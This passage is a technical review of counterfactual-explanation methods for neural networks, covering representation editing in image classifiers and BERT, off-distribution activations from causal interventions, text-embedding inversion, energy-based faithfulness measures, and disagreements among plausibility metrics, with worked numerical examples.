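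The researchers concede that their scores cannot detect this problem. A universal adversarial pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass both the flip test and the transfer test. If it also affected the model that measures the visible features, it could score well on diversity, sparsity and unbiasedness too. They therefore give more weight to Gain, the share of a classifier's errors that retraining with the counterfactuals removes. On blond hair, Gain was 35.5% for DiDAE and 23.4% for SCE.

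The 2025 paper treated similar pictures more favourably, as evidence of diversity. It reported that SCE had found two ways to reduce a smile, with heavy make-up over the mouth or a black outline around the face. These changes might show real weaknesses of the classifier, or they might be by-products of the search that happen to affect several networks. Drawing a similar black outline on other portraits by hand and running the classifier on them would help to decide between the two.

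## Inserting an edited representation directly into the network

A decoder can add patterns that weren't part of the intended edit, which the tests in the previous section are meant to detect. Researchers can also work without a decoder by running the original input through the network up to a chosen layer, overwriting some or all of the activations there, and letting the remaining layers compute the output. Goyal and colleagues did this when they replaced cells in the feature grid of one bird image with cells from another's. In the methods below, researchers calculate the new activations instead of copying them from a second image, so they can try to change one property and keep the rest the same.

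When only a linear head follows the edited layer, inserting the edited representation gives the same answer as calculating a latent flip. When the edited layer is earlier in the network, nonlinear layers follow it, and getting the exact result requires running them.

### Replacing a road with a building

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, edit the output of an image classifier's last convolutional layer, which is a grid with one vector z for each patch of the image. Their method learns two directions for every concept. The "decoding" direction, q, measures how much of the concept a patch contains, by the product q·z; the name does not refer to an image decoder. The "encoding" direction, v, is the direction the representation moves when more of the concept is present, so an edit should follow v.

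The portrait example shows why one direction can't be used for both measuring and editing. The encoding directions are v = (1, 0) for dark hair and (0.6, 0.8) for a beard. To measure hair without picking up the beard, q must be at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), and it must satisfy q·v = 1 so that one unit of hair gives a reading of 1. The only such vector is (1, −0.75). Suppose someone also edits along q until the hair reading has risen by 1. The edit is (0.64, −0.48), which also removes 0.6 units of beard. With w = (3, 4), the margin changes by 1.92 − 1.92 = 0, so the classifier appears insensitive to hair. The correct edit, (1, 0), raises the margin by 3.

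Doumanoglou and colleagues learn the directions without labels. They group patches so that each belongs to only a few concepts, which gives the decoding directions, and then estimate each encoding direction as

v = cov(z, q·z) / var(q·z)

using only the patches that contain the concept. This is the average change in the representation for each unit of change in the reading, and it guarantees that q·v = 1. One further part of the training ties the directions to the network's own behaviour. It moves all the patches of an image to a point where every concept detector is undecided, and adjusts the directions until the network's prediction there is as uncertain as possible too. The concepts get their names afterwards, from a comparison with labelled images.

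To set a concept to a desired level a, the edit is

z′ = z + (a − q·z)v

If a patch has a reading of 0.2 for "building" and *a* is 3, the edit adds 2.8*v* and the new reading is 3. Doumanoglou and colleagues chose *a* from the lowest 0.005% of readings in a large set of images when removing a concept, and from the highest 0.005% when adding one. That is about one patch in 20,000, so these edits go nearly as far as DiDAE's, which use the smallest and largest coefficients observed.

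They demonstrated the edit on a photograph that a scene classifier, a ResNet18, correctly labelled as a driveway.

| Edit to the representation | Predicted scene | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Driveway | 69% |
| Road removed | Driveway | 30.5% |
| Road replaced with building | Apartment building | 22% |
| Building removed | Driveway | 70.4% |
| Building replaced with airplane | Runway | 57% |

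In the intermediate steps, removing the road cut the classifier's confidence in "driveway" by more than half, while removing the building made almost no difference, so the evidence for "driveway" came largely from the road. The final predictions match what a person would expect, but the top one has only 22% confidence, which is low even with 365 kinds of scene to choose from. With a single photograph and no control edits, we also can't tell how often such a replacement works, or whether "building" would have had the same effect if it had replaced the sky.

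Another experiment in the same paper did include controls. Doumanoglou and colleagues took a set of 210 chess images, stamped the word "rook" on half of the rooks in the training set, and trained a small network to recognise bishops, knights and rooks. The network was 93% accurate on clean test images, but it classified every piece as a rook on stamped ones, and its accuracy fell to 34%. One of the learned detectors detected the stamp, and its encoding direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with a direction calculated from labels.

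The researchers then lowered the reading for the stamp wherever the detector found it. Accuracy rose to 65% on stamped images and fell by one percentage point on clean ones. Edits along the decoding direction brought no improvement, which is consistent with the hair example. Nine of ten random directions also brought no improvement, while the tenth raised accuracy by 15 points. These percentages are rough because the test set had only about 60 different images, but the difference between the two directions is large.

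The researchers also checked the directions by changing the pixels of images that contain a concept. They increased the reading q·z this way and recorded which way the representation moved. For about 90% of the concepts, the cosine between its path and the encoding direction was above 0.7. This suggests the directions are roughly right, but in the earlier round-trip example there was a large, unrequested change in hair colour even with a cosine of 0.87.

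### Syntax in a language model

Insertion has a longer history in language models, partly because a sentence can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can. Feder, Oved and colleagues proposed one of the first methods in *CausaLM* (2020). They trained the language model BERT further, adding a task that discouraged it from representing a chosen concept, and compared a classifier's predictions using representations with and without the concept. The extra training changes BERT's weights, so the two sets of representations may differ in more than that concept. The method also only removes information, so it can't change a property from one value to another.

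AlterRep, from Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, can set a property to either of two values and leaves the model's weights alone. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses when it chooses between "is" and "are". In the sentence

The skater the officers love [blank] happy.

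the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". A model that wrongly placed the verb inside the clause might make it agree with "officers" and choose "are".

The method has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them, using BERT's representations. Remove the direction it found, train another on what is left, and repeat until there are eight directions at right angles to one another.
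2. Split the representation h of the missing word into a part h_N that contains none of these directions and a component along each of them.
3. Give all eight components the sign for "inside" or all the sign for "outside", put the result back in the same layer, and run the remaining layers.

If each direction wᵢ has length 1 and points towards "inside", the two edited representations are

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ (inside)

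h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ (outside)

With α = 1, any component with the wrong sign moves to its mirror image, much as in Mirror-CFE. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4, so a component of −0.5 becomes +2 in h⁺ and −2 in h⁻. Even the edit that keeps the original sign quadruples the component's magnitude.

To keep information about singular and plural out of the directions, they put every verb in the training sentences in the past tense, where the form is usually the same for both ("the officer loved", "the officers loved"). They also used the same nouns inside relative clauses in some sentences and outside them in others, so the classifiers could not rely on vocabulary.

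The test measured BERT's error as the probability it gave to the wrong verb, as a share of the total for "is" and "are". The error averaged 8% before any edit. Moving the verb "inside" the clause raised it by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect in layer 7 of 12. Moving the verb "outside" lowered the error by at most two points, but there was little room for improvement. Among the sentences BERT had got wrong before the edit, moving the verb "outside" lowered the error by up to 16 points.

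The comparisons are more convincing evidence for this than the driveway example. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns were singular or both plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits using ten random sets of eight directions caused only small changes, which did not fit the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent the clause boundary partly in a way that is shared across types.

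The effect appeared only in the middle layers, 5 to 8, although linear classifiers could detect the boundary accurately in every layer. Thorat and colleagues found a similar mismatch in recurrent networks. Ravfogel and colleagues are cautious about the layers with no effect, because later layers are nonlinear and may use the boundary in a form that linear directions miss.

BERT still favoured the correct verb on average, even after the strongest edit. The boundary information in these eight directions matters, but BERT either has other ways of finding the subject or stores some of that information elsewhere.

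### Activations that the network does not produce by itself

All these experiments assume that the later layers treat an edited representation as they would a real one. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) shows that edited representations often fall outside the range the network produces on real inputs.

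Exchanging entries between two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose that a network's natural activations for one class have two entries and fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the disc's edge, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that this can happen in every convex shape except a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

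To measure the problem in real models, they use the earth mover's distance. It compares two sets of activations by finding the cheapest way to move one onto the other:

EMD(H, Ĥ) = min (1/N) Σ γᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − ĥⱼ‖

Here H contains N natural activations, Ĥ contains the edited ones, and γᵢⱼ is the share of point i that moves to point j. For example, suppose each activation is a single number, the natural activations are 1, 2 and 3, and the edited ones are 2, 3 and 7. Matching them in order moves the points by 1, 1 and 4, which is the least total movement possible, so the distance is the average, 2.

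Two samples of natural activations also differ from each other, so the distance needs a baseline. For each edit, Grant and colleagues find a natural activation of the kind the edit is meant to imitate. For an edit that adds a building to a patch, this would be the representation of a real patch with a building. If these natural counterparts were 1, 2 and 4 in the example, their distance from H would be 0.33, and the edited set's distance of 2 would clearly be too large.

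They applied this to three techniques for language models. One adds the average difference between two conditions to the activations, another passes activations through a sparse autoencoder, and the third, Boundless DAS, swaps part of one input's representation for part of another's. The distance exceeded the natural baseline for all three. With the sparse autoencoder, they made no edit, so compressing and restoring the activations was enough to move them away from their natural range.

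### When leaving the natural range is harmless

An experiment can use an unnatural activation without being misleading, because the unusual part may have no effect on later layers. For instance, the control edit (1.6, −1.2) from the round-trip example leaves the margin unchanged, however unnatural the resulting activation is. The changes that a layer's weights reduce to zero form the null space of those weights.

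An edit can also move a representation within a decision region. Suppose later layers use only the sign of an entry b, which is always about 3 when another entry, a, is high and about 1 when a is low. Copying b from an example with low a into one with high a creates a combination that never occurs naturally. The output stays the same because b is still positive, and the experiment correctly shows that later layers don't use this difference in b.

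Grant and colleagues stress that whether an edit is harmful depends on the claim being made. The control edit is harmless to a claim about the margin, but it would mislead anyone describing what each entry normally contributes.

### The expected answer by the wrong route

The more worrying case is an edit that produces the predicted output through a part of the network that real inputs never activate, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They construct a small example. A representation z has four entries and feeds three units:

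unit 1 = 0.75z₁ + 0.25z₂ + 0.5z₄ − 0.5

unit 2 = z₂ − 0.5

unit 3 = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄

Each unit outputs zero when its value is negative. The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A.

Each class has two natural representations. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), so a researcher adds this vector to the class B representations to see whether it turns them into class A.

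| Representation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

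The edit works both times, but this does not by itself show that the network uses this direction to tell A from B. (0, 0, 1, 0) changes class entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural representation. (0, 0, 1, 1) changes class through unit 1, which the network also uses to classify real members of class A. Both edited vectors lie outside the natural set, so distance alone would not separate the two cases, but recording which units become active does.

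As another check, Grant and colleagues propose moving the edited vector to the nearest mixture of natural class A vectors. In this example the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores zero. They take this to confirm that the flip depended on leaving the natural range. The test seems too strict, because an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, and a network need not treat it as typical. Here the mixture is exactly the average of the two natural class A representations, yet the network doesn't assign it to class A. The check also cancels the flip that went through unit 1.

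An edit may also have an effect that appears only in other circumstances, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant change. They extend the example with a third class, C, and a context value c that comes from elsewhere in the network. The class with the highest score wins, and A wins a tie with B:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + c − 1

For the edited vector that activates unit 3, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. When c is 0, the answer is A, as the researcher intended, but when c is 1, C scores 0.5 and wins. Unit 3 is inactive on natural inputs, so C can't win on those until c exceeds 1.25. Someone who tested the edit only in contexts where c was low would not notice that it had made class C much easier to reach.

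Finding every dormant change would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers at least test their edits in varied contexts and report how far the edited activations depart from natural ones. They also describe a rough automatic test that finds the natural activations nearest to the edited one, isolates the part of the edit that the usual variation among them doesn't explain, and adds that part to many other natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, the test counts the departure as harmless.

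How much of this applies to the driveway? After the layer that Doumanoglou and colleagues edited, the ResNet18 only averages over the grid and applies a linear head, so no silent unit can switch on. A linear layer can still mislead. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, the output is

y = z₁ − z₂ + 0.5z₃ + 0.5z₄

and z₁ always equals z₂ on real inputs, so the two cancel. Copying z₂ from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y changes from 1 to −1. It looks as though z₂ decides the output, yet on real inputs only z₃ and z₄ do. Perfect cancellation is unlikely in a real network, as they acknowledge. A weaker version could arise wherever an edit separates two features that nearly always occur together.

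AlterRep is more exposed to this problem, because several nonlinear layers follow the edit and α = 4 makes the edited components four times their natural size. However, Ravfogel and colleagues found similar trends with other values of α, and errors increased only in the sentences where grammar predicts they should. A purely accidental effect through a hidden pathway is therefore unlikely, although the size of the effect may not reflect BERT's normal behaviour.

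### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues then try to reduce the problem in distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for testing whether a network represents the variables of a simple program. DAS learns a matrix that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, some of which should hold one variable. An edit copies the values of those coordinates from one input's activations into another's, converts the result back to the original coordinates and runs the remaining layers. Training adjusts the matrix until the outputs match what the program would give. Because training depends only on the outputs, it doesn't prevent DAS from using a hidden pathway.

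Their remedy is an additional penalty, the counterfactual latent loss:

½‖ẑ − z*‖² − ½ cos(ẑ, z*)

Here ẑ is the edited activation, and z* is a natural activation, or an average of several, from inputs whose variables already have the values the edit should produce. If an edit changes the variable "number of objects" from 3 to 5 and leaves the colour red, z* comes from real inputs with five red objects. The penalty is lowest when ẑ equals z*.

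On a language model with seven billion parameters, a small amount of this penalty brought the edited activations closer to the natural ones without making the edits less accurate. The improvement was larger on an artificial task with ten classes, two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise. For that task, the researchers applied the penalty only to the meaningful coordinates and trained with it alone.

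| Training | Earth mover's distance | Edits with the expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output only | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Counterfactual latent loss only | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The two kinds of training are almost equally accurate, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference in distance. That difference mattered more when the researchers learned the coordinates on one group of classes and tested them on another with different spacing between the classes, where the new loss did better. Across 30 training runs, each additional 0.1 of distance was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in accuracy on the new classes. The runs used three different training objectives, so other differences between them may explain some of this relationship.

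Grant and colleagues do not present the loss as a complete solution. It penalises harmless and harmful departures alike, and a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out. The loss also needs natural examples with the right combination of values, which may not exist for an unusual edit. The earlier difficulty returns when z* is an average. In the four-entry example, z* for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network assigns to class B. For the large language model, Grant and colleagues avoided this by generating a matching example for each edit, so z* was a real activation.

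### Turning an edited representation back into a sentence

The other remedy is to find an input that produces the edited representation. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues did this for text in *Natural Language Counterfactuals through Representation Surgery* (2024). They encode a whole passage as one vector, change a property such as gender in that vector, and convert the result into a new passage, which they call a string counterfactual.

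The conversion relies on an inversion method from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues' *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). It works by repeated correction:

1. A model writes a first guess at the text from the target vector.
2. The encoder turns the guess into a vector.
3. A second model receives the guess, its vector and the target vector, and writes a better guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the vectors are close or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

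Each round re-encodes the text, as the round-trip test re-encodes a finished picture. The procedure recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (a token is a word or part of a word). Longer passages are harder to recover exactly.

Avitan and colleagues used string counterfactuals to see how intervening on a representation changes the text. In biographies, editing gender can change words other than pronouns, and those words suggest what else the encoder associates with gender. They also added the new passages to a classifier's training data, which reduced the classifier's bias.

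Text has an advantage over images here. It has no equivalent of a change of one brightness step, so every difference between two passages is there to be read. The inversion still makes mistakes, and these can look like part of the explanation. Take an invented example:

| Passage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | He worked as a nurse in Leeds for six years. |
| Inverted without an edit | He worked as a nurse in Leeds for seven years. |
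| Inverted after changing gender | She worked as a nurse in York for seven years. |

The change from six years to seven also appears without the edit, so it has nothing to do with gender. The pronoun change is intended. The edit may have moved the vector in a way that changed the city to York, or the inversion model may have made a new mistake. Telling these apart requires many passages. If cities change in 5% of passages without an edit and 6% with one, the change to York is probably an error. If they change in 30% of passages with an edit, the edit is affecting more than gender.

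### Choosing between insertion and decoding

Insertion avoids these reconstruction errors and the watermarks, beards and changes of city that a decoder may add. It is also fast, because it needs no generative model and runs only part of the network. But it produces no new input to inspect. In the driveway experiment, a viewer has to trust that the direction called "building" represents buildings, and that the edited grid resembles one that a photograph might produce. A decoded image or sentence is at least a real input, so the network's response to it is one that it can give in use.

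Insertion can answer some questions that other methods can't. AlterRep edits BERT's representation of a verb to encode that the verb is inside a relative clause, while every other word in the sentence shows that it is outside. No grammatical sentence could have both properties, so an inversion model would have to rewrite the sentence to make it consistent, which would also change the nouns or their order. The contradiction isolates the role of the clause boundary, but it is also bound to make the activations unusual, so controls such as the sentences without relative clauses are especially important.

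For an ordinary feedforward classifier, we can check the two methods against each other. Let z′ be the edited representation and z̃ the one that the classifier's encoder computes from the decoded picture. Running the classifier on the picture gives the same output as inserting z̃ at the edited layer. So if inserting z′ changes the decision but running the classifier on the picture doesn't, the disagreement must come entirely from the difference between z′ and z̃.

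A researcher can then move from z̃ to z′ in small steps, run the later layers at each step, and record the decision and which units are active. If the decision changes halfway, and all the active units are also active for real images of the target class, the decoder has probably drawn too little of the edit, and a stronger edit may succeed. If the decision changes just as the edit activates a unit that no real image activates, a better decoder is unlikely to help, because the change depended on a state that the classifier may never reach from a photograph.

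## Checking a counterfactual against what the model has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it resembles what the model has learned about the target class, whereas the tests so far mostly measure how a network responds to a counterfactual. If a classifier has learned to treat a scatter of grey dots as a 7, a faithful counterfactual for "7" should look like a scatter of grey dots. Their method, ECCCo (energy-constrained conformal counterfactuals, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024), searches for such inputs without a separate generative model.

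### Reading a classifier as an energy function

A classifier gives the probability of each class for an image, but it doesn't directly say which images are typical of a class. Energy-based modelling derives this from the class scores. The energy of an input is low when the model treats it as typical. For a target class t, ECCCo takes the energy to be minus the class's score before the softmax:

E(x|t) = −score_t(x), with p(x|t) proportional to exp(−E(x|t))

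Suppose a classifier with two classes, 7 and 9, gives image A scores of 10 for "7" and 5 for "9", and gives image B scores of 2 and −3. The softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, so it gives both images a 99.3% probability of being a 7. But their energies are −10 and −2, which makes A about 3,000 times (e⁸) as typical of a 7 as B.

Ordinary training does not determine this ratio, because its loss depends only on the classifier's probabilities. Another network could add 8 to both of B's scores without changing any probability, and A and B would then be equally typical. Two classifiers can therefore give the same probabilities for every image and still differ in what they have "learned" in this sense. Joint energy models have less of this freedom, because their training also lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of generated ones.

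### Drawing typical inputs from the model

To find out what a model associates with a class, Altmeyer and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It starts from a random input and repeats

xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2) ∇E(xⱼ|t) + ε rⱼ

where rⱼ is fresh random noise. (The printed formula leaves out the gradient sign ∇.) The gradient raises the class score, and the noise keeps the samples varied. After 500 steps, the result is one sample of what the model finds typical.

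Researchers often set the step size and the noise separately. Altmeyer and colleagues multiplied the gradient by 1 and used noise of size 0.01, but the formula requires noise of size 1.41 for that step. Their sampler therefore mostly moves towards points with the highest scores, and its results may be more extreme than a fair sample from the model's distribution.

They then define two measures:

- Unfaithfulness is the average distance from the counterfactual to the model's samples for the target class.
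- Implausibility is the average distance from the counterfactual to real examples of the target class.

For images, the distance is structural dissimilarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Averaging the distances stops a single odd example from determining the score, but it also favours inputs in the middle of a class, even when they resemble none of the samples. For example, if the samples are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the average distance to them is 1 from the centre and 1.27 from a point on the circle.

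### Adding energy and uncertainty to the search

ECCCo also uses conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's single answer into a set of reasonable answers. It requires labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. For each example, we compute 1 minus the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. We then find the value q that only a share α of these results exceed. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

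For example, suppose α is 10% and q is 0.7, so that a label needs a probability of at least 30% to be included in the set. An image with 55% for "7", 40% for "9" and 5% for "4" gets the set {7, 9}, while an image with 95% for "7" gets only {7}. With enough held-back examples, the sets miss the correct label about 10% of the time. This guarantee covers new data of the same kind, but not counterfactuals produced by an optimiser. ECCCo uses the size of the set only as a sign of uncertainty.

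The full search minimises

loss(f(x′), t) + λ₁ d(x′, x) + λ₂ E(x′|t) + λ₃ Ω(x′)

where Ω is a smooth penalty on large prediction sets. Without the last two terms, this is essentially the method of Wachter and colleagues. The classification loss levels off as the target probability approaches 1, but the energy term continues to reward a higher score. Lowering the energy directly also means that the search needs no samples, which serve only to evaluate the result. Altmeyer and colleagues found that the energy term sometimes pushed the search too far unless they regularised it.

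A variant, ECCCo+, searches over the data's principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. These form a simple latent space that is separate from the classifier.

### ECCCo against other methods

Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on eight datasets. The table gives results for California Housing, a dataset of house prices, with two kinds of classifier, an ensemble of ordinary networks and an ensemble of joint energy models. An ensemble averages the predictions of its members. The Schut method changes a few features at a time to make the model more certain, and REVISE searches a VAE's latent space. Lower numbers are better.

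| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Schut | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

These averages cover only valid counterfactuals. ECCCo produced a valid counterfactual in every attempt, while REVISE did so in 74% of attempts on the ordinary networks and 62% on the joint energy models.

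On the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals are the closest to what is typical under the model and the furthest from real data. On the joint energy models, they are fairly close to both. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals only when the model has learned plausible features.

Latent search reduced faithfulness for some models but not others. On the joint energy models, ECCCo+ was more faithful than ECCCo, and REVISE did about as well as ECCCo despite relying on a separate VAE. On the ordinary networks, restricting the search to principal components made the counterfactuals less faithful. The researchers suggest that vulnerable models respond to variation that the leading components leave out. The objection to searching another model's latent space is therefore strongest for classifiers that have learned implausible features.

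The evidence from images is much weaker. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, unfaithfulness ranged only from 0.243 for ECCCo to 0.248 for REVISE. Using a joint energy model did not make ECCCo's digits plausible either. Their implausibility was 0.46, compared with 0.35 for the Wachter method and 0.31 for ECCCo+. The joint energy model was only 84% accurate, so it may not have learned the digits well.

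### When the model's typical inputs are noise

One objection is that the inputs an ordinary classifier scores highest often look like noise. A linear classifier gives its highest score for a class to an image in which every pixel with a positive weight is white and every pixel with a negative weight is black. This image shows only the signs of the weights and may look nothing like a member of the class. A counterfactual's distance from it is therefore weak evidence of whether the counterfactual has changed the right part of a digit.

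Noisy samples could explain why the digit scores are so similar, since all recognisable digits may be about equally far from noise. But the scores were just as similar for the joint energy model, so the distance measure itself may be insensitive. One version of ECCCo did reach 0.10, but a low score was expected because it directly minimised the distance to the samples, which is what the test measures. Altmeyer and colleagues abandoned that version because it was slow and its counterfactuals were less plausible.

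They answer the objection by arguing that a model that has learned implausible features should get implausible explanations. In a follow-up, *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) try to improve the model instead of the explanation. During training, they repeatedly search for counterfactuals and use them in two ways. They lower the energy of real examples relative to that of finished counterfactuals, so that the model assigns higher likelihood to the real ones. They also train the model to classify unfinished counterfactuals correctly, treating them as adversarial examples. This reduced implausibility by up to 90% and made the models more robust to adversarial attacks.

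Retraining helps a developer who can still change the model, but it doesn't explain a network already in use. It also leaves part of the objection unanswered, because a classifier may give noise a very high score and still classify ordinary portraits by the hair. ECCCo's samples show which inputs the model would assign to the class, but not necessarily which features decided a particular case.

### Testing whether an explanation holds elsewhere

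An explanation also implies something about inputs other than the one it explains. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two tests of this. Consistency requires that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency requires that if an explanation given for one input is also true of a second, both get the same prediction, even if the second input received a different explanation.

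In their example, a classifier labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Suppose 100 photographs contain a zebra. The method gives "contains a zebra" as the explanation for 40 of them, and the classifier labels all 40 "savannah", so consistency is 100%. The other 60 have different explanations, such as "contains a baobab tree", and the classifier labels 45 of them "savannah". Sufficiency is 85%, because the classifier labels 85 of the 100 photographs with zebras "savannah".

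Calling a counterfactual x′ the closest input to x with a different label implies that every input closer to x keeps the original label. The sufficiency of x′ is the share of realistic inputs closer to x than x′ that keep that label.

In the Mirror-CFE example, the projection onto the decision boundary is at distance 1 from the original representation, and the reflection is at distance 2. Every point closer than the projection keeps the original class, so the projection passes the strict requirement. The reflection fails because the boundary cuts through the circle of radius 2 around the original representation. If inputs were spread evenly inside that circle, about 80% would keep their class.

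That percentage becomes misleading with more dimensions. For a representation with 512 entries, almost none of the volume within distance 2 lies beyond the boundary, so randomly chosen points would give a sufficiency of nearly 100%, even though the boundary is only half as far away as the reflection. Searching for a closer point where the class changes is a much stricter test. In pixel space, such a search would usually find an adversarial example, so few realistic counterfactuals would pass.

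Consistency is difficult to test on images because each counterfactual is usually unique. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is different, no finite sample can distinguish a perfect explainer from one that scores 50%. In an experiment with film reviews, explanations that highlighted every word should have scored 100% on both tests, but the estimates were zero because no explanation occurred twice. Researchers can get around this by grouping explanations, such as all the counterfactuals that add a beard to a portrait, but the result then depends on how they choose the groups.

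The scores also depend on the data. Dasgupta and colleagues divided census records into two groups with different proportions of high earners and found that the consistency of counterfactuals and three other kinds of explanation differed between the groups. A method that works well on celebrity portraits may therefore need retesting before someone uses it on passport photographs.

### Measures of plausibility disagree

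People can judge whether a counterfactual is plausible by looking at it, but they can't judge its faithfulness that way. Ge, Liu and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) that explanations would be unnecessary if people already understood the model. Researchers usually measure plausibility automatically. In *Does Target Class Matter?* (2026), Kareem, Bosman and colleagues examined whether the usual measures agree.

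They applied five methods to nine networks, six for handwritten digits and three for the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. For each network, they tried to change 100 images into every other class. Three of their measures were:

- IM1 uses a separate autoencoder for each class. It divides the target-class autoencoder's error on the counterfactual by that of the original-class autoencoder, so lower is better.
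- Similarity to the target class adapts the implausibility measure from ECCCo. Here it uses structural similarity to real images, so higher is better.
- Moran's I measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar brightness. It is near 1 for smooth regions and near 0 for random noise.

Moran's I is a statistic from geography, which Kareem and colleagues propose as a new check for images:

I = (n/W) · Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

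Here n is the number of pixels, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and x̄ is the average brightness. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixels i and j touch, including at a corner, and 0 otherwise. W is the sum of these weights. With these weights, a checkerboard also scores about 0, because each pixel differs from the neighbours at its sides but matches those at its corners. In one example, a 7 scored 0.72, and a counterfactual 3 with a checkerboard pattern in one corner scored only 0.45. The measure can detect such patterns, but it uses neither the classifier nor the target class, so a clean 9 would score well even if the target were a 3.

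The table gives the rank correlations across 22,877 digit counterfactuals and 12,353 photograph counterfactuals.

| Measures compared | Full agreement would give | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM1 and similarity | −1 | 0.014 | −0.066 |
| Moran's I and similarity | +1 | 0.262 | 0.17 |

IM1 and similarity are almost unrelated, and Moran's I is only weakly related to similarity. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of methods. On digits, a method guided by typical examples of each class had the best IM1 (1.08, against 1.60 to 3.46 for the others) but the worst similarity (0.14, against 0.50 to 0.57) and the lowest Moran's I. Its search uses an autoencoder, which may improve its IM1 score because IM1 is also based on autoencoders.

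The plausibility scores also leave out failed attempts, which complicates the comparison. PIECE, which edits features that would be unusual in the target class and renders the result with a GAN, had some of the best similarity and Moran's I scores on digits, but it reached the intended class in only 27% of attempts. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts and a 0 into a 1 in only 10%. A method that succeeds mainly on easy pairs may score higher on plausibility than one that also succeeds on difficult pairs.

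Kareem and colleagues did not compare the measures with human judgements, so we don't know which is best. It would be sensible to report several measures and the success rate for each pair of classes, and to look at the images.

### Equal accuracy, different counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can also differ greatly between classifiers that are equally accurate. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, study this with pretrained encoders whose weights stay fixed and linear heads trained on top. They calculate two quantities for each representation z. One is the approximate distance to the decision boundary,

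|g(z)| / ‖∇g(z)‖

where g is the difference between the two highest class scores. The other is local data support, measured as the distance from z to its 20th-nearest example of the target class. A short distance means strong support.

They then search for a change of class within a fixed distance of z and a fixed number of steps. For each dataset, the table compares the two encoders that were closest in accuracy.

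| Dataset | Encoders | Difference in accuracy | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ResNet50 and ViT | 1 point | 65 points |
| Simple shapes | ResNet50 and ViT | 1 point | 53 points |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50 and ViT | 1 point | 27 points |
| Film reviews | BERT and RoBERTa | 0 points | 19 points |
| Film posters with plot summaries | CLIP and SigLIP2 | 2 points | 15 points |

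Some of these differences may come from the scale of the encoders' vectors. If one encoder produces vectors twice as long as another's, the same search radius covers a relatively smaller region. Gemou and colleagues used the same radius for every encoder on a given dataset, so we can't tell how much of the 65-point difference reflects what the encoders learned.

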